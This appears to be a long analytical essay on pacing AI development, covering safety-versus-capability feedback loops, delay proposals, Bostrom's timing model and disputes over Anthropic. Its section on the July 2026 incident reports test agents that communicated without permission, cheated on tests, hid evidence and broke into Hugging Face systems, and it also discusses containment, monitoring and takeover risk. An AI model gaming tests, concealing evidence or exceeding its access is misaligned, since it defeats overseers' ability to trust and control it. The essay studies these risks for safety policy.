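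One compromise would be to let AIs decide but give people a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But a veto can be worthwhile even if people use it badly. Suppose an AI makes 95 good decisions and 5 bad ones, and people block 10 of the good ones and 3 of the bad ones. The veto still helps if a bad decision does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. Bad decisions are more likely to be that harmful in politics than in chess, because some political decisions can't be undone.

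The best reply is that people would use their veto most often against moral changes they disliked, which may be the ones they most need. A slave-owning society with a veto over its AI's decisions would probably have blocked abolition.

Greenblatt's plan for Redwood Research would have AIs manage urgent dangers but leave people to make the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The strongest argument for this division is that these choices, unlike the dangers, can wait. Waiting lets people take the AIs' advice later if their moral judgement turns out to be excellent, and avoids an irreversible mistake if it doesn't.

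Strategic and moral decisions may be difficult to separate, though. An AI that decides how much risk to accept to stay ahead of a rival is already making a value judgement, much like the government weighing its treaty. Bentham's Bulldog adds that keeping humans in control while we wait isn't neutral, because people can also entrench bad institutions. That risk is a good reason to stop anyone from making permanent choices early, but it applies to AIs as well as people.

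Pope Leo XIV is more concerned with who answers for a decision. According to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, he told AI scientists in October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AIs rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. A defender of this view can accept that an AI might make better decisions on average. Someone the state wrongly imprisons still needs a person who must explain the decision, can reverse it and may face punishment for it.

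Critics can reply that oversight is only formal if officials approve more AI recommendations than they can read. Leo's position therefore requires institutions that keep such decisions few and slow enough for people to examine, even when rivals move faster. He did call for institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles into practice.

The three positions disagree more about the future than about the present. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current AIs lack stable preferences, and wants people to consult AIs on high-stakes decisions before handing anything over to them. The sharpest conflict is over rights. The essay's preferred route to handoff is to give digital minds political rights, while Leo warns against granting AIs any rights at all. If some digital minds can suffer, refusing them any protection could be a grave wrong, but people could protect them from cruelty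 without letting them vote. Once digital voters outnumbered human ones, people could no longer reverse the decision to let them vote on their own, so voting is the right that can best wait until there is much stronger evidence that the six conditions hold.

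## What does faster capability progress cost safety?

People can put off handing strategic and moral decisions to AI until they have better evidence, but collecting that evidence takes time. How much time they have depends on how quickly AI capabilities improve, and AI now does some of the work of improving them.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops driven by AI labour. In the capability loop, AIs help build more capable AIs, which are then better at building the next ones. In the safety loop, AIs that people can already use safely help make more capable AIs safe, and those can then do more safety work. Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important part of this work, but AIs could also improve cybersecurity, estimate risks or design equipment for monitoring agreements.

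The safety loop can keep up either by raising the level of capability that people can handle faster than capability itself rises, or by making people better at judging risks and holding back. If AI labour speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on people, Carlsmith expects AIs to fairly quickly become too capable to control, unless developers hold back for a long time.

AI will probably speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability results are easier to measure. A developer can score a new model on coding tests, and an agent can use those scores to try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. Safety researchers have scores for known faults, but no score shows whether a model will behave well in a situation that nobody has thought to test. People have to make that judgement, and faster AI doesn't make them think faster. Being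 able to measure progress isn't always enough, though. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, models could measure their progress but still failed to match a published training technique.

### How safety falls behind

Suppose a company needs twelve months to build each generation of its AI and another twelve months to make it safe. One team builds the next generation while another makes the previous one safe, so the gap between building a generation and making it safe stays at one year.

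AI then speeds up building fourfold, to three months, and safety work twofold, to six months.

| Generation | Built after | Safe after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Second | 6 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Third | 9 months | 21 months | 12 months |
| Fourth | 12 months | 27 months | 15 months |

At first the company looks safer than before, because the first gap is only six months. But safety falls three months further behind with each generation. After one year, the company has built four generations and made one of them safe, and the gap for the fourth is longer than it was without AI.

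The gap would stop growing if the company took six months to build each generation instead of three. That would still be twice as fast as it worked before it had AI. A stricter company could refuse to start on a new generation until the last one was safe. It would then need nine months per generation, compared with 24 under the same rule without AI.

The example assumes that the safety team starts from scratch with each generation. If half of its work carried over, later generations would take three months to make safe, and the gap would stay at six months. But more capable models might need more safety work than earlier ones, and then the gap would grow faster than in the table.

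### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The speed-ups in the example are invented, and companies disagree about the real ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he attributes this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

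By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress a month later, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

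At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the lab's latest advances and quicker releases, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026).

Both statements could be true. Faridi uses the term for any technique that lets AI contribute to later versions of itself, and such techniques could matter a great deal without changing the overall trend, for example if they only make up for the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. The October finding is better evidence because it rests on measurements, while the November remark came from an executive with a product to promote. But the October finding describes the months before it, and an index might not yet show a speed-up that had just begun.

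Other evidence covers AI's contribution to research, which is easier to measure than how much it speeds research up. OpenAI's agents do about three workdays of effort for every human workday, and TasteVal found a rapid rise in how efficiently models choose experiments. Neither result shows how much sooner the next model will arrive. By Amdahl's law, if researchers spent 40% of their time writing code and AI did it instantly, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast. It is also hard to separate the effects of AI labour and more computing power when a company adds both at once.

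AI is clearly doing more of the work of building AI, but it is less clear how much this has changed the speed of progress. Companies may also be at different stages. Even a small speed-up in capability progress matters if safety work speeds up less, because the gap in the example depends on the difference between the two speed-ups.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Amodei's other reason for wanting to slow down is an incident from July 2026. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents that were meant to work separately began to cooperate, tried to cheat on the tests, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behavior.

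METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with each other without permission. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored. Some agents tried to hide evidence of cheating, but the investigators rarely found any that seemed motivated to deceive people.

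The agents were mostly stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. This fits the suspicion from the studies of cheating in research that agents break rules more often when they can't make progress honestly.

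The clearest lesson about pace is how slowly people understood what was happening. An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was, and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, more than seven weeks after the first observation. The attack had taken the agents a few days. As agents get faster, a company that needs weeks to piece together the warning signs will have less chance to act on them.

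However, the incident doesn't show that slower capability progress would have prevented the attack. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its released products have, and better monitoring might have stopped the agents without any slowdown. The outside investigation can't settle this because it covered only one week of the agents' behaviour and didn't assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The incident also isn't evidence of recursive self-improvement, since the agents were trying to pass a test rather than build a successor.

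Amodei's argument is mainly about future agents. A group that was just as misaligned but more capable could do far more damage, and Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months one could take over the entire internet. That timeline is a guess, but the reasoning is sound because the same fault becomes more dangerous as capability grows, so safety research has to fix it first.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed still, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. One reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their task, since communicating and hiding information helped them do so. This may well be right, but it is not very reassuring, because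 companies train agents to try hard at tasks.

OpenAI also calls the incident a warning shot, and paused some of its training afterward. The company says it will pace capabilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. The incident was mainly caused by an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late.

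### When safety work makes AI more capable

Speeding up safety research may not close its gap with capability research, because some safety research speeds up capability research too. Carlsmith lists this side effect among the practical risks of using AI for safety.

AIs will need conceptual reasoning for the parts of alignment research that experiments can't settle, such as deciding what a good result on an honesty test implies. A company might therefore train a model to find hidden assumptions in arguments and to notice when an experiment measures the wrong thing. The same skills would help the model work out why a training run failed, or which of ten ideas for a more capable AI is worth testing.

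The company in the earlier example builds four generations a year and makes two of them safe, so its backlog of unsafe generations grows by two a year. Better conceptual reasoning could make the backlog grow faster or slower.

| Effect of better reasoning | Generations built per year | Generations made safe per year | Added to the backlog per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both kinds of work go 50% faster | 6 | 3 | 3 |
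| Safety work goes 50% faster, building 30% | 5.2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Safety work goes 50% faster, building 20% | 4.8 | 3 | 1.8 |

If safety work and AI development speed up by the same percentage, the safety backlog grows faster, because development was already ahead in speed. To slow that growth, conceptual reasoning has to speed up safety work by more than twice the percentage it speeds up development. Nobody has measured whether it does. It seems more likely to if a company trains a model specifically for conceptual work, as Greenblatt suggests, than if the skill comes with a general increase in ability.

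The result changes if the company refuses to start a new generation until the last one is safe. It then has no backlog, and a 50% boost to both kinds of work just shortens each generation from nine months to six. Work that helps both safety and capability is therefore much less worrying in a company that already waits in this way.

Anyone who wants to limit capability research has to decide how to count work that advances both capability and safety. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count all of it as capability research, which stops a company from getting around a limit by renaming its projects. But training in conceptual reasoning would then have to compete with ordinary capability research for a limited allowance, and a company might drop it.

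Another approach, from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), is to require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and, with few exceptions, to publish the code and results. This would discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research, because publishing it would give it to their rivals. But for the same reason, it would discourage genuine safety research that is commercially valuable.

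### How much time would a delay buy?

Anthropic announced two delays in November 2026. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research.

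Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes an industry-wide, legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, has estimated what these measures would do. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results for two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

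| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

According to the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length. This is probably mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can use whatever it has learned by the time it starts the training run. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues more generally that a restriction leads to rapid progress later if it ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay.

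A waiting period provides more time because it applies again to every new model. It probably delays the second milestone more than the first because AIs do more of the research by then, so having to use an older model slows research more.

These figures depend on generous assumptions. The estimate for the 60–90-day wait is for a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, so a company that could exempt minor updates would slow down less. The 14-day figures apply only if a company keeps up the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All the figures are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. If AI contributes as little to progress as Google DeepMind found in October, a wait that forces a company to use older models would slow it down less.

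A waiting period has another advantage that these figures leave out. Amodei's proposal restricts only capability research, so safety researchers could use the newest model at once while capability researchers used an older one. This would slow the capability loop without slowing the safety loop. In the earlier example, a three-month wait could stretch building from three months to six, and safety would stop falling further behind. A 14-day wait would only reduce the gap added with each generation from three months to about two and a half. Both results are upper limits on the benefit, because a real company would keep building with its older models during the wait.

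The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to help greatly with safety but can't yet overpower people. Time gained then is worth more than time gained earlier, when AIs can do less with it. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers couldn't have learned much from the weak models of the time. But the sweet spot might be very short, or AIs might become dangerous before they become useful enough. Carlsmith also sees a case for starting early, because each slowdown gives companies and governments practice for the next. Outsiders also have little reason to believe a company that races now and promises to slow down at the last moment.

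### Waiting periods, limits on computing and proof of safety

Waiting periods are one of three main ways to pace AI development. Governments could also limit the computing power that companies use for capability research, or require proof that the next model will be safe before a company scales up. A temporary pause would be simpler than any of these, but Lifland and colleagues would use one only as a stopgap until the government had rules for resuming development.

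| Method | What companies have to do | What outsiders have to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use only older models for capability research | Which models did which work | Little immediate effect |
| Limit on computing | Spend less computing power on capability research | How companies use their chips | Better software may make up for less computing |
| Proof of safety | Show that the risk is low enough before scaling up | Whether the overall safety assessment is right | Nobody can check the assessment reliably |

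Waiting periods could be much longer than Amodei suggests. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed that companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress, but it would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

A limit on computing would slow companies down sooner. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share used for capability research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay very rapid AI progress by about a year. In their illustration, a company without a cap spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, so the cap would cut that amount by more than three quarters. If the company's total computing power doubled every six months, it would take just over a year to regain the amount it had lost for capability research. This rough check agrees with their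 estimate.

It also shows that fixed caps have a weakness, since capability research can grow again as companies buy more chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies slower growth in computing power instead. Its simple model implies that if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks AIs can complete will also grow half as fast. But the model rules out very rapid progress through better software alone, which is when people would most need the limit to work.

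Outsiders would have to check whether companies were obeying. Larsen and Dean would have each company record every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In the longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic method is too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control.

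Proof of safety, which requires companies to show that their risk is low, is the most attractive option in principle because it limits risk directly. Waits and caps slow safe projects as much as dangerous ones. Proof of safety would give companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient methods, and would let them move ahead when they had good evidence. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per month. Even that limit is high, since a company that stayed at it for a year would create a total risk of about 11%.

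But someone has to estimate the risk. If the five safety tests in the earlier example shared a flaw, a dangerous model could look safe, and a regulator who overlooked that possibility would approve it. If AIs had also written much of the evidence, the regulator might be even less likely to notice the flaw.

In August, Lifland and colleagues considered requiring proof of safety the ideal system if a government could run it well. The AI Futures Project now argues that it is the wrong way to pace AI at present. Amodei is more supportive of blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project has the better argument for now, because a waiting period or a cap still provides time when the safety assessment is wrong. A good assessment could later be a condition for relaxing the limits.

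In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as similar to or slightly better than deployment lags. Leaving politics aside, they recommend using both, since a cap slows companies immediately and a lag has longer-lasting effects. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would choose that one.

Governments may want to adjust any method of slowing AI progress as they learn more. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can know exactly when a slowdown will be most useful, and that pausing too early prevents people from learning when that time is. It proposes a firm cap on research computing, with a tax below the cap that rises as a company uses more. The cap would guard against dangers that might appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax against harms that grow gradually and give society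 time to adapt.

### What delay costs

The most obvious harm from delaying more capable AI is that people wait longer for its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose it would find a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If the treatment arrived four weeks late, about 7,700 people would die who could have lived, and if it arrived a year late, 100,000 would. The real number may be smaller, because clinical trials and manufacturing take time however fast the research goes.

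Pacing can also bring some benefits forward. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company takes computing power away from capability research and gives most of it to its customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. People would wait longer for better models but could use the existing ones much more.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines the opposite choice, in which customers give up computing power for safety research and new capabilities arrive on the same schedule. In Gan's economic model, moving customers' computing power to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research improved on this by less than one percentage point, if at all.

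That seriously challenges the case for pacing, since it suggests that safety research mostly needs more computing power and gains little from extra time. But Gan's model assumes that spending computing power on safety produces knowledge that lowers the later risk. If safety research has to wait for people to check the results, extra chips will help less and extra time more. Even in the model, a 51% chance of catastrophe remains. Gan also finds that how companies divide their computing power matters more if safety work advances capability too.

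Delay can also harm safety. People spend longer at each level of AI capability, so any risk from that level lasts longer. Safety researchers also have to wait longer for the more capable AIs that might help them most. Carlsmith accepts that holding capability back for long enough would stall the safety loop as well.

Companies also lose lead time when they slow down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But Lifland estimates that the same delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Both can be right if the company loses customers while it waits but keeps nearly all of its research lead. It would be wrong, though, to count six weeks as gained for safety and only three days as lost, because if research barely slows down, the world gains little time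 before dangerous AI arrives.

A rule that applied to every American company would roughly preserve their relative positions, but could still help rivals abroad. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can accept such a rule because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AIs do more of the research, more computing power would allow a country to run more AI researchers and experiments at once. Lifland and colleagues add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal.

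Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine. If a cap limited American companies to using 15% of their computing power for capability research, while Chinese companies used 64%, the United States would still have 1.35 units for that research and China 0.64. However, Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If the leading American company had a quarter of the country's total, it would then have about 0.34 units for capability research, roughly half as much as China's combined project. The cap could therefore put that company behind China even if the United States as a whole stayed ahead.

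## Should capability or caution come first?

People who want to pace AI usually still want companies to build superintelligence, only more slowly. Some critics think slowing down is a mistake, because capable AI is the fastest way to get safety and much else that people want. Others think companies should stop until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Most people in these groups agree that superintelligence could be enormously good or could kill everyone, so they mainly disagree about which work should come first.

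### Do weak models teach enough about strong ones?

One reason to build capability first is that researchers may learn little about strong models by studying weak ones. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

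In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies similar reasoning to the future. He expects a "safety windfall" once a system exists that people could turn into superintelligence, because researchers could then test the system itself and use its help. Safety would improve very rapidly for weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and more and more slowly after that. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to that level of capability and then pause, often for months or a few years, before full deployment.

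A company can get this benefit only if it has enough of a lead to pause. Bostrom acknowledges that today's leader is only a few months ahead. If every company hurries to the point where it should pause, several will get there at about the same time, and none will want to be the only one that waits. The argument therefore supports moving fast only if someone has already arranged the pause.

The researcher Tom Davidson would also choose an international pause in two years over one now, because a pause could be ten times as useful once AI can do much of the work. Even if the factor of ten is right, the later pause is better only if it is at least a tenth as likely to happen as one now, and only if nothing goes irreversibly wrong in the meantime. Waiting for the ideal moment also works only if companies can stop quickly when it comes. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right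 way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver thought.

Amodei thinks the argument no longer holds. He calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well, and thinks an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Geoffrey Irving is less sure how much researchers can learn from them. In an interview with Reed (2026), he says that all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and he expects a "phase shift" when models pass that level. If he is right, researchers may learn too little from even the best current models. But this is no reason to hurry, because the first model from which they could learn what they need to know might also be the first that could do irreversible harm.

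### Can capable AI do the safety research?

Another argument for putting capability first is that human alignment researchers are few and slow. If alignment research would take them decades, holding back AI also holds back the labour that could finish that research in time.

People who put caution first argue that an AI too weak to solve alignment doesn't help, while one strong enough to solve it may be unsafe to rely on because nobody has aligned it yet.

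Carlsmith's "sweet spot" would be a way out of the dilemma. Suppose that, on some scale of capability, AI becomes a great help with alignment at 50 points and unsafe to rely on at 70. If capability rises by 5 points a month, people have four months to use it safely. At half that speed, they have eight. But if AI becomes unsafe at 50 and useful only at 70, it is never both useful and safe, and extra time helps only if people can make progress some other way.

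Anyone who hopes AI will do the safety research has a reason to want fast progress up to 50 and slow progress after that. Greenblatt's plan for an early handoff follows this logic by stopping near the minimum capability needed. Nobody knows where either threshold is, or whether current models have already passed the first.

Developers could also raise the second threshold by containing their AIs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how AI 2040's Plan A would do this. AIs at the level of top human geniuses would work in heavily guarded data centres, with outbound connections so slow that copying an AI's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the contained AIs did and report anything suspicious to people.

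Even if containment stops a misaligned AI from escaping, the AI could still give people a flawed alignment method that looks sound. Plan A would therefore first use whatever reliable work people can get from these AIs to make them more trustworthy, and only then rely on their alignment research. The plan also allows years for this, which a company in a race wouldn't have.

### Would companies switch to safety in time?

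Even if there is a good time to use AI for safety, companies would still have to choose to do so. They already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capability. A company that doesn't move its people to alignment may not move its AIs there either. If it says it can't move people now because a rival is close behind, it will probably be able to give the same reason later for not moving AIs.

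Companies can answer that today's models are far from the danger point and that they will change course when models get closer to it. But the pressure to continue will probably be greater by then, because a month's delay means giving up more progress when AI is advancing faster.

They might also say they don't need to switch. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on alignment, and AI then multiplies everyone's output by 100. Alignment now gets the work of 5,000 researchers, although its share is still 5%. This could be enough if alignment gets harder slowly. But capability gets the work of 95,000, and AI probably speeds up alignment research less than capability research, so the same share of staff may produce a shrinking share of the progress.

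The companies' record is mixed. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in July 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. But critics of Anthropic point out that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

### The statement against Anthropic

Those critics made their case in *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

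The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, led the effort. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The share sale raised more than $81 billion.

The signatories want very different things. Irving wants governments to slow AI down, Nate Soares wants a global ban, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, is a leading advocate of faster progress. They can all object to a company that calls itself safe while it races, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a pause. The statement also doesn't claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, which it describes as racing too.

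Amodei gave Anthropic's side of the question twelve days later. His "Race to the Top" strategy is to adopt responsible practices and press other companies to copy them. For example, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. A leading company has more influence over others, but Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

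It is hard to tell whether this strategy has made the world safer, because nobody knows what the other companies would have done without Anthropic. In September the company promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed later that month, advocated similar steps. This fits a race to the top, although the attack on Hugging Face gave everyone another reason to accept outside evaluators. Any safety gain also has to be weighed against how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, which is just as hard to measure.

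Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a more basic complaint in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He says Amodei asserts, but doesn't argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The whole strategy depends on that belief, because a race to the top still ends badly if careful work by a company isn't enough to make superintelligence safe.

### How many lives does waiting cost?

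About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. On this view, building it is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, suppose everyone's death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean about another 1,400 years of life on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

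(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, though. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk, waiting is often better. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk at the start | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
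|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

People don't have to wait long if research is very fast. When research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and under the model it is the better choice only if the risk is very high.

Some of the results still look reckless. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best policy in the model is to launch as soon as the chance of extinction is below 19%. One reason is the simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population, because many people are still young. With that death rate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6%. For a long wait, the right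 figure is somewhere in between, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

In the model, advanced AI lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Someone who is already 20 and healthy would therefore lose very little by waiting another year, while an 80-year-old may not have many years to wait. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, and argues that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch.

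The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now, which is its most important limit. Bostrom acknowledges this and draws no policy conclusion from the results. His earlier work showed that when future generations also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic said that counting only existing people obviously shouldn't guide society. The reply was that voters and governments already care little about people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but it doesn't show that they are right to care so little. Many people alive today also want humanity to outlive them, and a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves that out.

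People also lose less by waiting if they can keep benefiting from the AI they already have. Irving told Reed that if companies stopped training new models, people could spend ten years getting better at using current ones, and the economy would keep growing. However, current models probably won't cure ageing, and a cure accounts for most of the benefit in Bostrom's model.

Some people fear that a pause would never end. The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on heavy investment that would be difficult to restart, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter" in which only gradual improvements in chips would move the field forward. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

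Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the risk of never restarting AI development is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. The worry and Grace's reply could both be partly right. An AI winter might last 30 years, which would be too long for many people alive today but short compared with forever. The danger is also smaller if companies only slow down, because they can still sell their existing models and investors can still expect better ones.

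### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it. Amodei rejects a pause partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. If American companies stopped alone, a Chinese company might overtake them and be less careful. The United States would then have no lead to use for safety work when it mattered most.

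This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but most proposals are for stopping together. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of how often people confuse the two. Under a joint pause, both countries would stop training new models but could keep using the ones they have. There are still good reasons to doubt that this would work, because China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

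A country may do better not to race if its rival doesn't, although people often assume that each country would want to race whatever the other did. In an example from Carlsmith, a country values a future that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70, and extinction at zero. The chance of extinction is 50% if the country races alone and wins, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither races.

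- Racing while the rival holds back is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50.
- Holding back together is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63.
- Holding back while the rival races is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.

As in the earlier stag hunt between two companies, the country does best by doing whatever it expects its rival to do, even if nobody enforces an agreement. If the shared future is always worth the average of the other two, this holds as long as the country values a future led by its rival at more than about 11. A country that always assumes the worst about its rival can therefore cause the race it fears. Carlsmith adds that the example fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, since that side will race regardless.

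A harder question is whether one company should stop even if nobody else does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises the case against stopping alone. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, survival depends on frontier companies and employees who take alignment seriously, so a campaign that persuades them to stop or resign makes survival less likely.

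Mowshowitz replies that reasonable versions of such a campaign probably help both plans, because resignations attract attention. There is some evidence for this in *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which reports that public attention to AI risk surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over the risk of extinction. But several chief executives called for a slowdown in the same days, so the resignation wasn't the only cause.

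*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a way for a company to pause alone that would set it back less. The company would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on one definition with every rival. If it resumed after two months, it would have lost at most about two months. That is still most of a three-month lead, so the company would need a good reason to think that others might follow.

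### Proposals for an international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think almost any attempt to build superintelligence soon would kill everyone. According to Bostrom, they propose that countries indefinitely ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and have suggested that genetically engineered geniuses could help people manage the transition.

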